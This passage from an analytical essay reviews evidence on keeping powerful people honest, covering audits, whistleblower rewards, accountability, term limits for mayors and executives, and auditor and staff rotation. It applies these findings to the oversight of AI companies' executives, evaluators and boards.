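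The effect of the 2002 law itself is harder to determine. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that American companies increasingly used accounting adjustments to manipulate their profits until 2002, and did so less afterwards. But after 2002 they made more use of real business decisions to change their profits, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The collapse of Enron had also frightened executives and auditors, so the law may not have caused the change.

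The shift resembles what happened in Indonesia, where officials who expected an audit hired more of their relatives. The shift still improves honesty in one respect, because a company that cuts its research budget to meet a profit target has earned the profit it reports, although investors may not realise what it gave up.

### Employees who know

Employees often know about a fraud before any auditor does. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. Journalists and industry regulators also exposed more cases than the SEC.

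Money seems to encourage employees to report fraud. American law lets people who expose fraud against the government keep part of the money it recovers. This matters most in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed about 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare may differ in other ways, but the gap is large, and most whistleblowers need some compensation for the damage to their careers.

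Rewarding whistleblowers may also deter fraud. Since 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act has offered people who report securities fraud to the SEC between 10% and 30% of any penalties above $1 million. In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Philip Berger and Heemin Lee found that fraud fell more at companies newly exposed to paid whistleblowers than at companies that similar state laws already covered. The true fall may have been larger, because they could count only detected frauds and rewards should increase detection.

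Employees' willingness to report wrongdoing depends partly on their relationship to the wrongdoer. *Psychological and Hierarchical Closeness as Opposing Factors in Whistleblowing* (Batolas, Perkovic and Mitkidis, 2022) pooled 22 experiments in which 4,316 participants said how willing they would be to report a wrongdoer. People were less willing to report a friend or trusted colleague than someone they were less close to, by 0.46 standard deviations. They were more willing to report a peer at their own level than someone at a different level, by 0.34 standard deviations. If willingness follows a bell curve, about 63% of those asked about a peer would be more willing to report than the average person asked about someone at a different level.

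The two effects often counteract each other, because people tend to make friends with colleagues at their own level. Batolas and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why so many witnesses say nothing. They cite a survey in which nearly 30% of employees who had seen misconduct at work didn't report it, and earlier research in which those who reported senior people were more likely to suffer retaliation.

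A chief executive has no peers in her company. The other top executives come closest, but if she appointed them, they may be her friends as well as her subordinates. The people most likely to know that she is lying may therefore be among the least willing to say so. This is an inference from the two findings, and Batolas and colleagues studied what people said they would do rather than what they did. But the inference fits the finding that fraud stays hidden longer where a chief executive has appointed more of her colleagues.

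### Having to explain oneself

Besides threatening punishment, oversight may improve behavior by making people expect to have to justify themselves. In *Leader power and self-serving behavior*, Diana Rus, Daan van Knippenberg and Barbara Wisse (2012) found that holding leaders accountable restrained the powerful ones more than those with little power. The study looked at how much leaders favored themselves, not whether they lied.

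In *Masters of the Universe* (2013), Marko Pitesa and Stefan Thau found that power made people more likely to serve their own interests when making financial decisions for others. Having to justify how they reached a decision reduced this effect, but having to answer for the outcome did not. Someone who answers only for results can gamble on good luck or hide bad results afterwards. An optimistic chief executive who counts next quarter's sales early is similarly betting that later sales will cover the gap.

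Accountability can also make people less candid. In their 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people thought more carefully and self-critically if they knew beforehand that they would have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they didn't know. If they knew the audience's views, they tended to move towards them. If they had already committed themselves, they put their effort into defending what they had done.

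A board that the chief executive appointed is a poor audience by these standards, because she usually knows what its members think and what will satisfy them. If they ask her to explain a decision after she has announced it, she is also likely to defend it better rather than describe it more honestly. A director who wants the truth would do better to tell her in advance that he will ask for the test results as well as the decision they led to.

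### Checkers for AI companies

AI companies have so far mostly chosen their own reviewers. OpenAI's directors chose the law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal, and Anthropic appoints the experts who review its Risk Reports. Such reviews can still be honest, but a reviewer who hopes for more work from the company has a reason to be lenient, as auditors in Gujarat did when the factories they audited chose and paid them.

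In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this whatever its competitors did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. An evaluator inside a company could see far more than the company publishes. She could compare a safety report with the original test results, much as Olken's engineers compared a village's accounts with the actual road.

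The evaluator's independence would depend on who sent her. The companies' promises are voluntary, so each company can end the arrangement, as Anthropic ended its promise to pause. If the company also chooses and pays the evaluator, it can replace her with someone more lenient, as the factories in Gujarat could replace their auditors. Working closely with the company's staff could also make her more lenient, since people are reluctant to report colleagues they trust. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who think auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat experiment gives some reason for more hope, because the same audit firms became much more truthful when their incentives changed.

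AI companies could copy most of the Gujarat reform. They could all pay into a common fund, and a public body could use it to hire evaluators and assign them to companies at random. A second team could repeat a random sample of the tests without warning. Random assignment might be the hardest part, because about 40 audit firms took part in Gujarat and there are probably far fewer teams able to test the most advanced AI models. Evaluators in a small group would also find it easier to guess who might repeat their work.

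The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is closer to the system for listed companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). But the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, whereas a listed company breaks the law if it publishes accounts without an audit.

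The committee would also be only as independent as the board it comes from. Musk and Zuckerberg each have enough votes to replace their company's directors, so a committee member who backed the auditor against one of them could lose her seat. At Anthropic, a trust elects most of the directors, which gives a committee there a better chance of standing up to the chief executive. If a company hires and pays its own auditor under the accord, the main protection against the chief executive choosing a lenient auditor is a committee he can't replace.

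Two California bills from 2025 would give the state a larger role in oversight. As introduced, SB 813 would let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and withdraw approval from those that did the job badly. But developers would still choose their certifier, and they might prefer the most lenient one, as factories did in Gujarat. A certificate would also give them a defence against some lawsuits over injuries, which would strengthen that incentive.

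As introduced, AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with a state agency and would let the public report misconduct by auditors. Registration would make it easier to identify an auditor with a bad record. But Gujarat certified its auditors and could revoke their certification, and almost three in ten of their readings were still false. The threat of losing certification did little to deter false readings when hardly anyone checked them and factories chose their own auditors.

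California's SB 53 already bars AI developers from retaliating against staff who work on safety risks and report serious dangers or breaches of that law to the authorities. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. Because the developer runs that channel, staff who use it have to trust the developer to protect them, but the developer can't stop them from going to the attorney general instead.

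California's SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward. If the state paid them up to 30% of the fine, as the SEC does, the law's maximum fine of $1 million would yield at most $300,000. That is a lot of money for most people, but not for an employee with millions of dollars in shares that might lose value if she spoke up. Larger fines would allow larger rewards. It would also help to let departing employees keep the shares they have already earned, whatever they say about the company, because they would then lose less money by telling the truth.

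## Do term limits and rotation keep powerful people honest?

Auditors and whistleblowers make deceit riskier for people in power. Another approach is to limit how long anyone can hold power. The ancient Greeks and Romans rotated their most important elected offices, and many modern democracies limit how long a president or mayor can serve. Evidence on whether such limits make officials more honest is mixed, because a limit removes one temptation but creates another.

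Suppose a mayor could gain $100,000 by overstating the cost of a road. There is a 30% chance that voters would find out and throw her out at the next election, and another term is worth $500,000 to her. Leaving aside fines and prison, the lie pays when

g > p × F,

where g is the gain from deceit, p is the chance of exposure, and F is the value of the future terms she would lose. Here p × F is $150,000, so she tells the truth. But in her last permitted term F is zero, and the lie pays.

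Now suppose there is no term limit. Over 12 years she fills the town hall with people who owe her their jobs, and the chance of exposure falls to 10%. Her expected loss is only $50,000, so she gains more from the lie than she expects to lose, even though she could still win another term. A term limit stops her from building up that much protection, but it also means that every mayor who reaches the limit serves a last term with no reelection to worry about.

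### Mayors who can't stand again

Since 2000, Brazilian mayors have been able to serve two terms in a row but not three. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used reports from Brazil's random audits to compare 270 mayors in their first term with 206 in their second. Auditors linked 5.5% of the money they checked to corruption under first-term mayors and 7.4% under second-term mayors. Ferraz and Finan report that mayors who could run again misused 27% less. After adjusting for differences between the mayors and their towns, they estimated that second-term mayors stole about $55,000 more.

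Much of the theft involved rigged purchasing. The town of Itapetinga received $110,000 for school lunches and invited bids 16 times. Twelve of those invitations drew only one bid, from a firm owned by the mayor's brother, because the town had posted each notice an hour before the deadline.

Second-term mayors differ from first-term mayors in other ways. They have won twice, so they may be better politicians, and they have had more time to learn how to steal. Their towns may also care less about corruption. The table shows how the gap changed when Ferraz and Finan tried to adjust for these differences.

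| Comparison with second-term mayors | Gap in share of money misused (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All first-term mayors, no adjustment | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| All first-term mayors, adjusted for mayor and town | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Incumbents narrowly won or lost in 2000 | 2.8 to 4.7 | 1.9 to 2.9 |
| First-term mayors who later won re-election | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| First-term mayors who had been mayor before | 3.8 | 1.4 |
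| First-term mayors who had been mayor or a local legislator before | 2.7 | 1.7 |

Limiting the comparison to close elections accounts for differences between towns, but the estimates vary with how Ferraz and Finan adjusted for the margin of victory, and the smallest could easily be due to chance. The comparison also can't separate the effect of being in a last term from the effect of experience, because mayors who narrowly won reelection are in their last term and have more experience.

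The last two rows of the table address experience. Mayors who had returned to office after serving some years earlier already knew how a town hall works, and they still misused less money than mayors who couldn't stand again. When the comparison includes former local legislators, the gap is smaller and no longer statistically significant, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Ferraz and Finan also looked at violations that voters would hardly notice, such as badly stored medicine or health money spent on teachers. First-term and second-term mayors committed these about equally often. If second-term mayors had simply become more skilled at breaking rules, they would probably have broken more of these too. First-term mayors also became more successful at winning federal grants for public works as the election approached, which looks like an effort to please voters. Ferraz and Finan concede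 they can't fully rule out learning, but an approaching election explains the pattern better.

Their theory also shows why re-election is weak evidence of honesty. Suppose half of all new mayors are honest, and 60% of the others behave well in their first term because they want a second. If voters re-elect everyone who behaved well, 50 honest mayors and 30 dishonest ones return out of every 100. The share of honest mayors rises from 50% to 62.5%, but the share who steal also rises, from 20% in the first term to 37.5% in the second, because all 30 dishonest mayors who return then steal.

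The gap between first-term and second-term mayors was about 9 percentage points in towns without local media, but it nearly disappeared in towns that had local media or a public prosecutor. A mayor in his last term may still fear a reporter or a court, which could explain why the gap was smaller in towns with local media even though voters need news to punish a mayor. The final term therefore seems to do most harm where mayors had only voters to worry about.

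### Mayors who stay longer

Evidence from Italy supports the other side of this trade-off. *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement* (Coviello and Gagliarducci, 2017) studied 28,058 auctions for public works between 2000 and 2005. Firms competed by offering a discount on the town's maximum price, and the average job was worth €540,000.

In close elections, an extra term for the mayor reduced the number of bidders by about 11% and the winning discount by about 6%. Local firms won slightly more often, and the share of contracts won by the top firm rose by about a quarter. The average job cost about €3,400 more, well under 1% of its price. Coviello and Gagliarducci's plots show a clear change in the number of bidders and in repeat winners, but not in the discount, so the evidence for higher prices is weaker.

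Under long-serving mayors, jobs took longer to finish and towns paid more even for standardised goods, whose quality hardly varies. This suggests that these mayors weren't paying more to get better work. Coviello and Gagliarducci think that mayors and local contractors need time to build corrupt relationships. They found that new mayors were more likely to replace the official who ran the auctions, which would break up such a relationship if one existed. They had no direct evidence that any mayor had done anything wrong.

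It is hard to tell how much of the Italian result comes from mayors' longer time in office and how much from their being in a last term. Italy introduced a two-term limit in March 1993 but didn't count terms that had begun before then, so some long-serving mayors could still stand again. But in the close elections, only 22 of the 1,553 second-term mayors could, so nearly all the mayors who had served longer were also in their last term.

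Coviello and Gagliarducci's second method handles this better. Mayors who first won office just before the reform could serve two more terms, while those who first won just after it could serve only one more. The comparison is mostly between third-term and second-term mayors, and in the full data the great majority of both groups couldn't stand again. The results were similar to the first method's, which suggests that a long stay in office itself does some harm.

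Italian mayors in their last term did slightly better than others who had served as long. They attracted about 10% more bidders and gave fewer contracts to local firms, though prices were no lower. A last term as mayor often wasn't the end of an Italian politician's career, which may explain why this result differs from the Brazilian one. About 46% of these mayors later won another post in the same town, such as councillor. In Brazil, only 12% of second-term mayors won back the mayor's office in 2008, and 9% ran for higher office. In the formula, F had fallen much further in Brazil. In small Italian towns, where fewer mayors could expect promotion, those in their last term did worse than others.

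Neither study measured lying. More theft in Brazil probably meant more false documents, but an Italian mayor may be able to steer contracts to a friend without lying.

### Chief executives and directors

Ali and Zhang (2015), in *CEO tenure and earnings management*, found that chief executives overstated earnings more in their early years than in their later ones, especially where investors and boards watched them less closely. If they behaved like Brazilian mayors, they would instead report honestly until their last year or two. Ali and Zhang suggest that new chief executives want to impress investors who don't yet know how good they are. They also found more overstatement in the final year, but only after a statistical adjustment, so the evidence for a final-year effect is weaker.

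Cella, Ellul and Gupta (2014), in *Learning through a Smokescreen*, also found that manipulation was highest at the start of a manager's tenure and fell steadily afterwards. *Managerial tenure and earnings management* (2015) found a different pattern in Chinese companies, where managers were cautious when they started, became more aggressive over the next few years, and then became cautious again.

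Replacing chief executives often could therefore make company accounts less reliable. If accounts are least reliable in a chief executive's first three years, a company that changes its chief executive every six years spends half its time in that period, while one that does so every 12 years spends a quarter. But boards tend to dismiss chief executives whose results disappoint, and these may be the ones who exaggerated most. Those who last ten years could have been more honest, or better at the job, from the start.

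These results also concern manipulation milder than outright fraud. Khanna and coauthors linked fraud to chief executives who had appointed many of their colleagues, and appointees accumulate over the years. But Davidson and coauthors found no rise in fraud with a chief executive's time in office. This evidence does not clearly support a fixed limit.

Limiting directors' terms presents a similar problem. Mark Beasley (1996) compared American companies that had committed accounting fraud with similar ones that hadn't, and found that fraud was less likely where outside directors had served longer, perhaps because new directors don't know which questions to ask. Sterling Huang and Gilles Hilary (2018), in *Zombie Board*, found that the quality of financial reporting improved as directors gained experience but declined once they had served for a long time. Britain's corporate governance code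 treats more than nine years on a board as a sign that a director may no longer be independent.

### Auditors who have to leave

A mayor who can't stand again no longer needs to please the voters she is supposed to serve, but a last term should make an auditor more honest. If his contract can't be renewed, he has less to lose by telling the truth about the company he is supposed to check, because he no longer needs to please it.

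Italy has long required listed companies to change their audit firm. A firm served a three-year term and could win renewal twice, so it had to leave after nine years. In *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (2016), Mara Cameran, Annalisa Prencipe and Marco Trombetta found that companies' accounts were more cautious in the auditor's last three years than in the first six. This is consistent with auditors going easier on clients while they still hoped for renewal.

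But rotation has costs. Cameran and other colleagues (2015) found that newly appointed auditors in Italy worked extra hours and charged less at first, then raised their fees by more than the discount. The quality of reported earnings was also lower in the first few years after a change. South Korea required rotation between 2006 and 2010, and Soo Young Kwon, Youngdeok Lim and Roger Simnett (2014) found higher fees but no significant change in quality. The European Union now generally requires large listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, with extensions in some cases. The United States lets companies keep the same firm but requires the lead partners on an audit to change every five years.

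Rotating auditors also does little if the company being audited picks the replacement. In Gujarat, auditors had to leave a factory after three years, but they still wanted work from other factories, and false readings were common.

### Officials who meet a new briber each time

Governments also rotate officials. In 1998, Germany's federal government issued a directive to rotate staff in posts vulnerable to corruption, and some customs administrations move staff between offices at regular intervals, according to the anti-corruption centre U4. The effect is hard to measure, because nobody knows how many bribes officials took before, and governments often introduce rotation just after a scandal, when officials are being careful anyway.

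Klaus Abbink tested rotation in a laboratory in Bonn. He described the experiment in *Staff Rotation* (1999) and published it as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004). Each session had nine "firms" and nine "officials", though the instructions did not use such words. In each of 30 rounds, a firm could offer an official up to 9 points. An official who accepted received three times the amount offered, but there was a 0.3% chance that both players would lose all their earnings and have to stop playing.

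The official then chose between two decisions. The honest one gave her and the firm 36 points each. The corrupt one gave the firm 56 points and her 30, and took 3 points from each of the other 16 players. Since favoring the firm lost her 6 points and nothing forced her to do it after she took the bribe, a selfish official would take the bribe and decide honestly.

In the original game, each firm dealt with the same official throughout, but in Abbink's version a computer formed new pairs every round.

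| | Same official every round | New official every round |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered (points) | 2.93 | 1.65 |
| Corrupt decisions | 43.3% | 14.3% |

Rotation reduced corruption by making it harder for firms and officials to rely on each other. Officials were about as willing as before to accept bribes, but they did less in return, because a firm couldn't reward the same official next time for helping, and an official who kept the money without helping didn't have to face the same firm again.

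Abbink ran the two versions at different times, so he didn't randomly assign participants to them. Later experiments mostly produced similar results. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries were less likely to return a briber's favor under rotation, and German firms offered fewer and smaller bribes. In *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020) studied officials who had committed to returning favors. As many firms offered bribes under rotation as without it, but officials accepted fewer and made fewer corrupt decisions.

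None of these experiments measures all the drawbacks of rotation for a government. Abbink points out that officials who keep changing jobs need more training, know less about each case and may need higher pay. The experiments also show how to break up a corrupt relationship between two people, which doesn't help against someone who acts alone to deceive the public.

### Terms of office at AI developers

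None of the five frontier AI developers compared earlier appears to limit how long its chief executive can serve. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to run the company largely indefinitely through their special share. OpenAI seems to have made Altman harder to remove. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports, citing documents from the Musk trial, that dismissing the chief executive now takes two-thirds of the directors who aren't employees. A simple majority of the non-profit's board used to be enough. If the report is right, the new rule would not have kept him in the job in 2023, because every director who wasn't an employee voted to dismiss him.

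Term limits for chief executives would have an uncertain effect on honesty. They would stop executives from spending 20 years surrounding themselves with people they had appointed. But an executive in his last year might hide a safety problem that would come out under his successor, and a new one might exaggerate to impress investors. Requiring executives to keep their shares for several years after leaving would give them something to lose if a lie came out later, but also a reason to keep old lies hidden.

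A term limit on jobs also wouldn't restrain people whose power comes from their shareholder votes, such as Page and Brin at Google. Zuckerberg could step down as chief executive and still choose the board. To restrain such people, a limit would have to cover votes as well as jobs, and Musk and Zuckerberg have enough votes to block that change.

The case for rotating the people who check AI companies is stronger. Companies could give an outside evaluator one long, nonrenewable term, so that she has time to learn how their models work but no reason to please them near the end to get reappointed. The head of the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, serves a single 15-year term, for example. The companies would also have to accept evaluators they hadn't chosen, or the same few teams would rotate among clients they still needed to please.

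Anthropic has done nearly the reverse with the trustees who elect most of its board. They serve one-year terms so that the other trustees re-evaluate them often (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). The trustees choose their own successors (forum user loops, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026) and can reappoint one another, so a trustee who wants to stay needs her colleagues' approval every year. That is better than needing the chief executive's approval, but the trustees must consult him and the directors about appointments, so a trustee who keeps asking him awkward questions may worry about what he will tell her colleagues.

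Once the founders' special share is gone, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups with three-year terms that end in different years, according to The Standard. This would protect both honest and complacent directors by making it harder to replace a majority of the board at once. OpenAI does not appear to publicize a fixed term for its directors, so a director there who doubts the chief executive may have no guaranteed time to investigate him.
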